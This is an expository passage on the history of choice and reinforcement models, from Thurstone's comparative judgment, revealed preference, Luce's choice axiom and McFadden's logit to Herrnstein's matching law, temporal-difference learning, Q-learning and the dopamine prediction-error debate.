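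Thurstone soon applied his law of comparative judgment to moral opinions. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalled using it to measure how serious people thought various offences were, and described the spread of responses to a stimulus as its subjective ambiguity. In a study he published in 1931, 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, were shown 13 kinds of delinquency in pairs and chose which of each pair deserved the harsher punishment. The method used their choices to give each offence a number. About a week later, after seeing a film about a gambler, the children made the comparisons again and judged gambling more severely.

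Thorndike has a small place in this history through his work on educational testing. He had built a scale for grading handwriting, and Thurstone noted that Case V was the unstated theory behind it. But neither the scale nor Thurstone's law deals with how consequences change behaviour. The psychologist John Staddon, in his book *Behaviorism*, even calls Fechner the nineteenth-century ancestor of the mentalists, the psychologists whom the behaviourists opposed.

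### Samuelson's consistent shopper

Thurstone also applied his methods to economics. In 1930 he asked one person to choose between hypothetical combinations of hats, shoes and overcoats, and used her answers to draw her indifference curves, which join combinations she liked equally. The economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that answers to hypothetical questions are poor evidence of what somebody would buy.

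Paul Samuelson had already proposed using purchases alone. In "A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour" (1938), he set out to explain demand while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He needed only a rule of consistency, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B never buys B when she can afford A.

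Suppose that apples and pears both cost £1, and a shopper spends £5 on four apples and a pear when she could have bought two apples and two pears for £4. She breaks the axiom if pears cost £3 the next week and she buys the two apples and two pears for £8, although her old bundle would have cost only £7.

Samuelson's model of the shopper has no noise, so her second purchase shows that no fixed ranking explains her choices. Thurstone would treat the same purchase as evidence that the two bundles are close in value. The softmax rule combines the economists' idea of inferring preferences from choices with the inconsistency that Thurstone studied.

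Samuelson's claims about the mind changed. In 1938 he wanted to do without utility. By 1948 he wrote that a consumer's behaviour in the market reveals her preferences, if she has a consistent pattern of them, which suggests that preferences exist behind the behaviour. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that a stronger axiom, which rules out longer cycles of inconsistent purchases, makes a consumer's behaviour equivalent to following a consistent ranking. Samuelson accepted the result. Stanley Wong, in *The Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (1978), argues that these were three different projects, and that the last largely restored the theory the first was meant to replace.

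Behaviourism may well have encouraged economists' retreat from psychology, but it can't have started it. Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden, in *The Road Not Taken* (2007), trace the retreat to Vilfredo Pareto, who was already trying to base economics on choices instead of sensations around 1900, before Watson launched behaviourism. Shira Lewin, in *Economics and Psychology* (1996), links the retreat in this period with the influence of behaviourism and positivism.

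Samuelson and Skinner both held fellowships in Harvard's Society of Fellows in the 1930s, a few years apart, and both used the language of operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept's meaning lies in the operations used to measure it. A shared influence is therefore at least as likely as a direct influence of one on the other.

Like the behaviourists, Samuelson insisted on behaviour as evidence, but he did not borrow their view that past consequences explain it. His method requires a shopper's tastes to stay the same while prices change. Amartya Sen later objected that people may also choose for reasons other than preference.

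### Bradley and Terry's ratios, and Luce's axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons, with taste tests of food in mind. Each item has a positive number π, and item i beats item j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j)

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with a π of 3 beats an item with a π of 1 three times out of four. Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula in 1929 to rate chess players, whose results do not depend on preference. Bradley and Terry assumed only stable probabilities and independent comparisons, and did not explain why a taster might change her mind. If we write π as exp(s), the probability depends only on the difference between the two values of s, and the formula becomes the softmax rule for two options.

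The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general formula in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) from an assumption he called the choice axiom. The axiom implies that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available, a property known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, if a diner chooses fish twice as often as pasta when those are the only dishes, the axiom implies that she will still do so after the restaurant adds soup, whatever share the soup takes.

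The formula follows quickly, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. Take the full menu and give pasta a v of 1. Give every other dish a v equal to its probability divided by the probability of pasta, so that fish gets 2. By the axiom, these ratios hold on every shorter menu too. Since the probabilities on any menu must add up to 1, the probability of choosing dish i is

v_i / Σ_j v_j

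Setting v_i equal to exp(βV_i) gives the softmax rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that economists call the model logit, that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists call it softmax, and that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes it.

In Luce's theory the choice itself is probabilistic, and he did not need anything like Thurstone's fluctuating reactions to explain why. His axiom is still a claim about people, because it could be false of them, though he calculated that a reliable test would need very large samples. He also applied it to learning, in a model where the outcome of a choice multiplies the v of the chosen response by some factor. That made the rule available to theories of reinforcement, but the axiom doesn't depend on any theory of learning.

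### McFadden's unobserved reasons

Daniel McFadden, an economist, wanted to predict choices such as whether people would drive to work or take a bus. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that he published as a book chapter in 1974, justified the formula by random utility. The utility of option i to a traveller is

U_i = V_i + ε_i

V_i depends on things the researcher can observe, such as the fare and the journey time. The error ε_i covers everything else, including the traveller's tastes. She picks the option with the highest U.

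This traveller doesn't have to be undecided. If she always drives because she has a bad knee, and the researcher doesn't know about the knee, its effect on her choice becomes part of the error. McFadden's probabilities can therefore describe how a population divides among the options even when each person's choice is certain, and the noise may be only the researcher's ignorance.

To get the softmax rule, suppose that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that an error is at most x is then

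exp(−e^(−x))

Suppose that option 1's error happens to be x. It beats option j if ε_j is below x + V_1 − V_j, which has probability

exp(−e^(−x) e^(V_j − V_1))

Because the errors are independent, the probability that option 1 beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. We then multiply by the density of x, which is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), and integrate over all values of x. Substituting t = e^(−x) and writing A for the sum of e^(V_j − V_1) over all the options, including option 1 itself, leaves

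P(1) = ∫_0^∞ e^(−At) dt = 1/A = e^(V_1) / Σ_j e^(V_j)

Dividing every error by β turns each V into βV and gives the rule in its usual form. A large β means small errors. The rule also implies that choices can reveal only β times the differences in value. Somebody who cares a lot about her options but has large errors will choose just like somebody who cares little and has small ones.

The Gumbel shape is mainly a mathematical convenience. For choices between two options, Thurstone's normal curve gives almost the same probabilities once the scales are adjusted, and some other distributions give Luce's rule exactly. With three or more options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent errors that gives Luce's rule.

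One argument for the Gumbel distribution doesn't rely on convenience. Suppose that people choosing between tea and coffee would split in the same proportions if the waiter brought three identical cups of each, and that the same holds for any menu and any number of copies. If the errors are also independent, they must follow the Gumbel distribution. But this argument gives each identical cup of tea its own error, which is hard to explain if the errors represent the drinker's tastes.

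A researcher can use the formula without accepting any of this. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarks that logit can be "used (misused)" without reference to a theory of choice. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) offer another interpretation of the noise, from neuroscience. They start from the well-documented variability of neurons' responses to the same stimulus, which would put at least some of the noise back inside the chooser.

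### The red bus and the blue bus

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu gave a counterexample to the axiom. A music lover chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony three times out of five. She does the same with another conductor's recording of the symphony, and has no preference between the two conductors. Luce's rule gives the quartet a v of 3 and each recording of the symphony a v of 2, so when all three are on offer, she should choose Debussy with probability 3/7. The rule implies that adding a second recording of the same symphony makes her choose Beethoven more often than not, although she usually prefers Debussy to either recording.

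In the better-known version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that differs only in colour. Since commuters don't care about the colour, the two buses must have equal shares. The axiom also keeps the shares of the car and the red bus equal, so each of the three gets a third. This implies that a sixth of commuters would stop driving because some buses are blue. A more sensible prediction is that half will still drive and a quarter will take each bus.

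The softmax rule fails here because its derivation from random utility requires independent errors, and the errors for the two buses are correlated. A commuter's unobserved reasons for avoiding the red bus, such as a long walk to the stop, are also reasons for avoiding the blue one. Thurstone's full equation had allowed for this correlation through r. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a computable model that allows correlated errors.

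One could defend Luce's rule by treating the two buses as a single option. This works for the buses, but someone has to decide in advance which options count as the same, because the formula doesn't determine this. Some listeners consider two recordings of a symphony the same thing, while others consider them very different.

Steverson and colleagues cite a choice experiment by Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) that supports a model in which the brain scales its response to each option by the values of all of them. In such a model, adding even an option that resembles neither of two others can change the odds of choosing one over the other.

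### Herrnstein's pigeons

Psychologists in Skinner's tradition found a similar formula by a different route. Herrnstein's *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961) described three hungry pigeons in a chamber with a red key on the left and a white key on the right. Pecking a key sometimes earned four seconds' access to grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which the wait between rewards was unpredictable. Herrnstein varied how often each key produced a reward but kept the total at about 40 rewards an hour. In one condition, for example, the average interval was 2.25 minutes on one key and 4.5 minutes on the other.

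The pigeons divided their pecks in nearly the same proportion as their food. This is the matching law:

B_1 / (B_1 + B_2) = R_1 / (R_1 + R_2)

B_1 and B_2 are the rates of pecking on the two keys, and R_1 and R_2 are the rates of reinforcement the bird obtains from each key. The largest deviation was only about 8 per cent.

This result depended on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between keys, during which no peck could produce food. When Herrnstein removed the delay, two birds that were getting about 66 per cent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks on it. He thought that without the delay, food sometimes arrived just after a switch and so reinforced switching.

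Herrnstein first suggested that the birds pecked each key independently, at a rate proportional to the food it produced, without choosing between the two. But experiments with a single key did not show such a simple relation.

Herrnstein (1970), in *On the law of effect*, therefore treated all behaviour as choice. A pigeon with one key can also preen or look around, and these activities bring some reinforcement of their own, at a rate R_e. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions behind his equation: the animal's total rate of behaviour is a constant, k, and it divides this total by matching. It follows that

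B = kR / (R + R_e)

If R_e is 20 reinforcers an hour, the animal devotes half of its behaviour to a key that delivers 20 an hour and three quarters to a key that delivers 60. The effect of a reinforcer thus depends on what else is available, a factor missing from Thorndike's law.

### The same rule on two scales

Matching and softmax are both Luce rules. In matching, an option's v is its rate of reinforcement, R. In softmax, if we take the rate to be the option's value, v is exp(βR). Choice between two options therefore depends on the ratio of their rates in matching and on the difference between their rates in softmax.

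Suppose that two keys pay 40 and 20 times an hour. Matching gives the richer key 40/60, or two thirds, of the pecks. For softmax to agree, exp(20β) must equal 2, so β is ln 2 / 20, or about 0.035. With β fixed at that value, the rules disagree about other pairs of rates:

| Payments per hour | Matching: share of the richer key | Softmax: share of the richer key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
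| 60 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 80 and 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 140 and 120 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Doubling both rates makes no difference under matching, and adding 100 to both makes no difference under softmax.

Herrnstein's 1961 experiment barely distinguishes matching from softmax. He kept the total reward rate constant, so the ratio and the difference between the two keys' rates always changed together. If we fit softmax to his two-to-one condition, it predicts that a key rewarded five times as often as the other will get a 0.80 share of the pecks, and matching predicts 0.83. The birds' deviations were larger than that gap. For the condition in which one key was never rewarded, softmax predicts a share of 0.89 for the other key and matching predicts 1. The result there slightly favours matching.

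Softmax gives exactly the matching law when the value is the logarithm of the reward rate and β is 1, because exp(ln R) is R. Animals often undermatch, meaning they favour the richer option less than matching predicts. Rats did so substantially in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*. With log rates as values, undermatching corresponds to a β below 1. An animal that responds in a ratio of 2 to 1 when its food comes in a ratio of 3 to 1 has a β of about 0.63. A researcher therefore can't estimate β from behaviour without first choosing a scale for the values.

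### Do animals maximise?

On two variable-interval schedules, a bird that matches gets close to the maximum amount of food, because food that has become available on one key stays available while the bird pecks the other. Visiting both keys is therefore a good policy, and the pecks on the poorer key are mostly not mistakes, though they may look like the occasional errors of a bird trying to get the most food.

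Matching and maximising require different choices if one key gives food according to the number of pecks. Suppose a pigeon makes 3,000 pecks an hour. Key A gives food for one peck in 50 on average. Key B makes food available about 20 times an hour, at random moments, and the food stays available until the bird pecks that key. Under matching, both keys must return the same amount of food per peck. This happens when the bird makes about 980 pecks on B and 2,020 on A, which gets it about 60 rewards an hour. But a peck every 30 seconds would collect most of B's food, so a bird that made only 120 pecks on B and 2,880 on A would get about 75.

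In 1979 Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on schedules of this kind and found that they came closer to matching than to maximising. Howard Rachlin and colleagues replied in 1981 that animals maximise a wider utility that includes leisure. An interval schedule lets a bird rest without losing much food, so time spent on it may be worth more than the food alone. Their reply could be right, but it is hard to refute unless somebody measures the value of leisure separately. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), maintained that behaviour settles where the average returns from the alternatives are equal, which maximises reinforcement in some environments and not in others.

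Matching may reflect the schedules more than the pigeons. Staddon (2020), in *The Role of Theory in Behavior Analysis*, points out that on an interval schedule, the longer an animal neglects one option, the more likely that option is to yield food at the next response. Almost any sensitivity to reward will therefore produce some responding on both options. In 1983 Hinson and Staddon simulated animals with various rules for staying and switching. The simulated animals tended to undermatch, but their overall behaviour always fitted a generalised version of the matching law. When food depends on the number of responses for both options, real animals usually settle on the better one. This also satisfies the matching law, but trivially, since an option that gets no responses yields no food.

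Matching can even violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Prelec and Herrnstein, in *Feedback functions for reinforcement* (1978; online 2016), noticed that, in their equations, the preference between a ratio schedule and an interval schedule depends on whether a second interval schedule is present. If we give the invented pigeon a key C with the same schedule as B, it also pecks C about 980 times before C's food per peck falls to A's level. Those pecks all come from A, which drops to about 1,040, so the bird now pecks A and B almost equally, where it used to peck A about twice as often. Luce's formula still fits the food that the bird obtains, but the schedules don't have fixed values.

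It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. According to *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, many experiments have found that college students respond variably and are fairly insensitive to changes in the schedule. Their responding followed the schedules more closely when they had another task to do at the same time.

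## How reinforcement became a reward signal, 1948 to 1998

While psychologists were arguing about what reinforcement does to animals, a few mathematicians and engineers were trying to build it into machines.

### Pleasure, pain and matchboxes

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London on whether machines could be intelligent. One of his designs, the P-type machine, had an input for pleasure and another for pain. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) explain in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that the machine has a table with an entry for each of its states, and the entry, a 0 or a 1, determines which state comes next. Many entries are blank at first. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills it with a 0 or a 1 at random and marks it as tentative. Pleasure from the trainer makes every tentative entry permanent, while pain erases all the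 tentative entries.

In a simplified example with five states, the machine moves from state 2 to state 4, finds a blank, picks 0 and moves to state 3, which already has a tentative 1. If the trainer now gives it pleasure, both entries become permanent. The machine has not yet used the entry in state 3 on this run, so that entry may have had nothing to do with what pleased the trainer.

Turing had no suitable computer and ran his machine on paper. In 1950 he wrote that he had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought rewards and punishments could be at most part of teaching. He pointed out that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted a separate channel for instructions. His 1948 report had little influence on what followed. It was not published until 1968, and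 Copeland and Proudfoot found no sign that other pioneers of neuron-like computing knew about it.

In 1961 Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Sutton and Barto explain that it had a matchbox for each position in the game, containing coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After the game he added beads to the boxes he had used, or removed some, depending on the result. Suppose a box holds four red beads and four blue ones, and MENACE plays red and wins. If Michie adds three red beads, the probability of red rises from 4/8 to 7/11, or about 0.64. The bead counts work like the v's in Luce's choice rule, and Michie changed them according to the law of effect.

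Marvin Minsky, who had described a learning machine in his 1954 doctoral thesis, set out a general scheme in 1961 in which a machine produces varied behaviour and a trainer sends it a signal that makes its recent decisions more or less likely in future. The trainer has to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. Minsky borrowed Skinner's word "operant" for this scheme because the signal only selects from what the machine already does.

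In the simplest version, a machine turns right with probability p, and a rewarded right turn changes p to qp + (1 − q). If q is 0.9 and p starts at 0.5, two rewarded right turns raise p to 0.55 and then 0.595. Psychologists had developed rules like this to describe animals. Suppose the reward is on the right in 70 per cent of trials and on the left in the rest, and each trial moves p towards the rewarded side. Then p settles around 0.7, and the machine chooses correctly 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always turning right would be correct 70 per cent of the time. Minsky thought psychologists had overrated this matching of choices to reward frequencies, which is not a very rational strategy. He wanted a machine that solved problems, so he had no need for a rule that reproduced a rat's mistakes, as a psychologist may.

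### Sharing out the credit

A game of chess may contain forty moves by each player but only one result. Minsky used the term "credit-assignment problem" for the question of how to divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. MENACE hardly solves this problem, because a win adds beads for every move it made, including any blunders. It therefore needs many games before good moves become more likely than bad ones.

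Minsky suggested borrowing secondary reinforcement from psychology. A second device would learn which signals from the environment usually came before a reward, and would produce its own reward signals when they appeared. The machine could then reinforce its own progress through a long chain of subproblems. He also saw a danger that a machine that supplies its own rewards might come to value things that are no longer useful.

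Arthur Samuel had already used a similar method in a draughts-playing program, which he described in 1959. The program gave each position a score and adjusted it towards the scores of positions likely to follow. According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel mentioned neither Minsky nor animal learning, and was apparently inspired by a suggestion about chess from the mathematician Claude Shannon. The idea therefore has origins in game-playing as well as in psychology.

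### The hedonistic neuron

In the 1960s and 1970s few researchers studied trial-and-error learning, although some thought they were. In *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (2019), Barto blames the word "error" for the confusion. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer for each example, and the program reduces its error, the difference between its answer and the correct one. In trial-and-error learning, a critic only evaluates what the program did. Barto compares this to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how it should have been made.

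Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, thought that machine learning researchers had lost interest in agents that want something. He proposed that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist that treats excitatory inputs as rewards and inhibitory inputs as punishments, and changes its connections to get more reward. He also rejected homeostasis, the idea that living systems mainly work to keep their condition constant. Barto recalls in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, that Klopf thought intelligence was about maximising and improving instead.

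Maximising a total was a break with Hull's theory, in which animals act to remove a need. It is also hard to reconcile with the later theory of Timberlake and Allison, in which a child reads more to restore her usual balance of activities, because a learner seeking balance stops when it has enough and a maximiser would continue.

The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to find out whether Klopf's hypothesis was worth pursuing. Andrew Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1970s. Richard Sutton, who had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, applied to Amherst at Klopf's suggestion and became Barto's first doctoral student. The two had several years to read the history of the idea in psychology and computing, and they decided Klopf was right that trial and error had been neglected. Most later work, though, treats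 the whole agent as the hedonist instead of a single neuron.

### Learning from surprise

Sutton and Barto also took up an idea from the study of Pavlovian conditioning. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats learned very little about the light, although the shock had followed it every time. This effect, called blocking, suggests that pairing two events isn't enough for learning, and that the outcome must also be surprising.

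Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule in 1972. In simplified form, the change in the strength of a stimulus on each trial is

ΔV = α(λ − V_total)

λ is the strength that the outcome can support, for example 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present, which serves as the animal's prediction, and α is a learning rate. If α is 0.2, the noise goes from 0 to 0.2 after one shock and to 0.36 after two. Once it has reached 1, the rat fully predicts the shock. When the light joins the noise, λ − V_total is 1 − 1, so the light gains nothing.

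According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the rule captures many, but not all, of the known facts about this kind of conditioning. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published essentially the same rule in 1960 for training circuits to recognise patterns.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule fails to predict a kind of learning that matters for long tasks. Suppose a dog learns that a light precedes food, and then hears a tone before the light on trials without food. The tone can also start to make the dog salivate. But λ is 0 on those trials, so the rule gives the tone no positive strength.

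Sutton's temporal-difference learning fills the gap by comparing predictions made at successive moments. When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward R, the temporal-difference error is

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error, δ, is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state, s. The agent then adds αδ to V(s), its estimate of the old state's value, where α is the learning rate. A positive error means that things have turned out better than the agent expected, or now look likely to.

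Suppose a tone always leads to a light, and the light leads to food worth 1, after which the trial ends. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with all values starting at zero. On the first trial, nothing changes when the light follows the tone. When the food arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light follows the tone again, but this time the error is

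0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45

and the value of the tone rises to 0.225. There was still no food at that moment. The light has begun to act as a reward, which is what psychologists mean by secondary reinforcement. With more trials, the value of the light approaches 1 and that of the tone approaches 0.9.

The same error can also guide the agent's choice of actions. In the actor-critic design, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983, a critic learns the values and an actor chooses actions. A positive error makes the actor's latest choice more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a trained rat finds a lever that turns on the light, pressing it produces an error of about 0.9, so the rat should press more even without food. But each time the light comes on without food, its value halves, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the rat has less reason to press the lever. Real secondary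 reinforcers fade in much the same way.

The three researchers tested their design on a problem that Michie and Roger Chambers had used in 1968, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave the program no information about how to balance a pole, and its only feedback was a penalty when it failed.

### Bellman's equation and Watkins's thesis

Optimal control had a separate solution to the problem of delayed consequences. In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied how to choose a sequence of actions when each one affects what is possible later. He expressed the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

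v(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each possible next state, then averages these totals, weighting each by its probability p. The value of the current state is the highest of these averages across the actions. Dynamic programming finds the values that satisfy this equation, often by working backwards from the end of the problem.

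The method requires every probability to be known in advance and calculates what to do without trying anything, whereas a cat in a puzzle box learns by trial and error. Sutton and Barto think this difference, together with the separation between disciplines, explains why researchers were slow to connect the method with learning.

The connection is the temporal-difference error. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it can't calculate the average in Bellman's equation, but each step it takes gives it one sample, R + γV(s′). The error is the difference between that sample and the agent's current estimate. If the agent adjusts its estimates slightly at each of many steps, the samples average out. Ian Witten had published a rule of this kind for controlling an MDP in 1977, but Sutton and Barto didn't find out about it until 1981.

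Chris Watkins fully joined the two traditions in his 1989 doctoral thesis. His method, Q-learning, learns a value for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose that Q(s, a) is 4, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the action brings no immediate reward. In the next state, one action has a value of 10 and another a value of 2. The agent picks the worse one, perhaps to find out more about it. Q-learning still uses the 10, so the value of the earlier action moves halfway from 4 to 9, which is 6.5. If the rule had used the value of the action the agent took, the earlier action's value would have fallen to 2.9.

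This differs considerably from Thorndike's account, in which a cat's response gains strength from the satisfaction that follows it. The earlier action in this example gains value from a better next action that the agent could have taken but didn't, because the learning rule includes the max from Bellman's equation. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best values in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times, which no animal could do, and reduces α at a suitable rate.

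Biologists have since argued that ordinary associative learning can do something similar. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, a model animal that learns only from primary reinforcement can optimise single actions but not sequences of them. When the model adds conditioned reinforcement (also called secondary reinforcement), the animal can optimise sequences in much the way dynamic programming does. This shows that an animal *could* maximise this way in a world simple enough for the model. Real animals may not, since Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons came closer to matching than to maximising.

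### What came from where

By 1998, when Sutton and Barto published the first edition of their textbook, reinforcement learning had absorbed ideas from several fields.

| Idea | Main source |
|---|---|
| Consequences select behaviour | Thorndike's law of effect |
| Whatever predicts reward acts as a reward | Secondary reinforcement in animals, and Samuel's draughts program |
| Learning depends on the gap between prediction and outcome | Rescorla and Wagner, and Widrow and Hoff |
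| Rewards are numbers that the agent adds up over time | Optimal control |
| The world consists of states, actions and transition probabilities | Bellman's Markov decision processes |
| Behaviour should make the total as large as possible | Optimal control, and Klopf's hedonism |
| The agent can use a model of the world to plan | Control engineering, with a parallel in Tolman |

The contributions of psychology and engineering can't be completely separated. Klopf wanted his neurons to maximise before Barto and Sutton had connected their work with dynamic programming. Psychologists have also described animals as maximisers, as Rachlin did with pigeons that value leisure, and *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* calls the idea that individuals behave as if they maximise some measure of value a common theme in behavioural psychology. But the law of effect doesn't require maximisation, and the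 mathematics of maximising a sum in an MDP came from control.

Tolman's connection to this lineage is less direct. He thought a rat learns what leads to what, but many behaviourists resisted explaining behaviour by expectations and maps inside the animal. The simplest temporal-difference agent would fail his test of latent learning. In a maze without food, all its rewards and values are zero, so its errors are zero and it learns nothing. When it first finds food, only the last place before the food gains value, and that value spreads back by about one step per run. Blodgett's rats, by contrast, improved abruptly the day after they first found food.

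An agent with a model of the maze can do better, because it already knows the layout and only has to work out a route to the food. Engineers had their own reasons to use models, and dynamic programming requires one, so it would be misleading to say they got the idea from Tolman. A closer link to psychology is the maze-solving machine that J. A. Deutsch described in 1954, which he based on his own theory of behaviour. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that researchers spent much of the 1990s debating whether learning was better with or without a model, and ended up wanting both at once.

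### Found afterwards or fixed beforehand

A psychologist finds out whether something is a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour. A designer stipulates a reward signal before any behaviour occurs.

If a robot that is rewarded for leaving a maze never gets any faster, its designer can call that a failure, because her standard doesn't depend on what the robot does. Skinner had no such standard for the pigeon. The designer also avoids the charge of circularity that Meehl had to answer, because the reward is written in the program, where anyone can read it before the robot acts.

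In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error, δ, changes behaviour, rather than the reward signal itself. Once an agent fully expects food, the food produces an error of zero and strengthens nothing further, although the behaviour would weaken if the food stopped coming.

*The power of associative learning* gives each state a genetically determined primary reinforcement value, so an animal's values come from evolution rather than from a designer. A biologist cannot observe these values directly and has to infer them from what the animal does or from what would have helped its ancestors, which puts her in something like Skinner's position. Frankenhuis and colleagues (2019) treat reinforcement learning as a collection of algorithms inspired by Thorndike and Skinner, and explicitly not as a theory of how animals learn.

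### What behaviour analysts have in common with it

Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who continue Skinner's work, have taken an interest in what computer scientists did with reinforcement. In *The dynamics of behavior*, Staddon (2020) reviewed the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook for the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. Elsewhere, Staddon has developed a view of operant learning that partly overlaps with Sutton and Barto's.

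Staddon writes in *Radical theory* that by the 1970s the idea that operant learning resembles Darwinian evolution had become generally accepted. Behaviour varies, and reinforcement selects among the variations. Barto says the same of reinforcement learning, which must generate alternatives before it can select among them. He adds that the agent has to remember which alternative worked in which situation.

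Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated an experiment of Skinner's in which pigeons received food at intervals regardless of what they did. Skinner thought that each bird repeated whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. Staddon and Simmelhag found a more regular pattern. Just after food, the birds engaged in what they called interim activities, and towards the end of the interval each bird settled into a terminal response that continued until the food came. They concluded that a theory needs principles of variation as well as principles of reinforcement. In their account, principles of variation explain why an animal behaves in ways that suit a situation before any reinforcement, and reinforcement only eliminates some of that behaviour.

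In reinforcement learning, the designer usually supplies the list of actions, and the algorithm can't do anything that isn't on it. An algorithm that can only drop a coin or hold it will never start rubbing two coins together the way the Brelands' raccoon did.

A strict follower of Skinner might also object to the value function because it is an inner state that nobody observes. But Staddon defends theories with internal states as compact representations of the data, and cites one of Skinner's own statements in support. On his view, a value function is acceptable if it predicts behaviour with few terms. Some behaviour analysts now question a more basic assumption, that reinforcement works by strengthening responses.

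### Dopamine and the prediction error

In the 1990s, researchers found what seemed to be the temporal-difference error in the brain. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired rapidly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then did not arrive, their firing dropped at about the time it was due.

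In a 1997 paper in *Science*, Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague showed that the temporal-difference error behaves the same way. For the trained agent, the tone is worth 0.9 and the light 1. If the tone comes at an unpredictable time, the value just before it is close to zero, so the error is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the food arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If no food arrives, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

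Sutton and Barto had developed the rule before these data existed. Sutton now calls the match perhaps the greatest interaction ever between engineering and the natural science of the brain, though he is judging his own work. Recordings alone don't show that the firing causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does, using a version of Kamin's blocking experiment in rats. The rats already expected sugar from one cue, so they should have learned little about a second cue added to it. But they did learn about the second cue when the experimenters stimulated their dopamine neurons at the time of the sugar, so the stimulation seems to have worked like a real surprise.

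Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory of dopamine in 2022. In their account, an animal that gets a reward looks back for whatever reliably came before it, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. When they gave mice sugar at random times, the dopamine response to it grew with experience. A simple prediction-error account has trouble explaining this, because the mice should, if anything, have come to expect some sugar in that place and responded less to it. The same laboratory found that mice with a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward, spread over the same total time, learned about ten times as much from each pairing, which a rule that makes a fixed adjustment on each trial can't easily explain.

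Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which mice received extra rewards between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the original cue shrank when the extra rewards came without a signal, but not when a different cue signalled them. The 2022 account failed to predict this result. Temporal-difference learning did predict it, provided that the model represented the waiting time between trials suitably. This condition weakens the defence, because a theorist who can choose the states after seeing the data can make temporal-difference learning fit many results.

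Other work in 2025 suggests that dopamine has more than one function. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that in one part of the mouse striatum, a region that receives dopamine, the dopamine signal reflected how unexpected an action was, not how much reward followed. Such a signal would strengthen whatever the animal does repeatedly, which is close to the law of exercise that Thorndike gave up around 1930. The dispute was still open in 2026, and the prediction-error theory remains the standard account, but it is less secure as a complete theory of dopamine than it looked in 1997.

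### Wanting without liking

Even if the theory is right, a prediction error doesn't measure pleasure. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when the monkey gets juice unexpectedly but not when it expects the same juice, and we have no reason to think that expected juice gives the monkey no pleasure.
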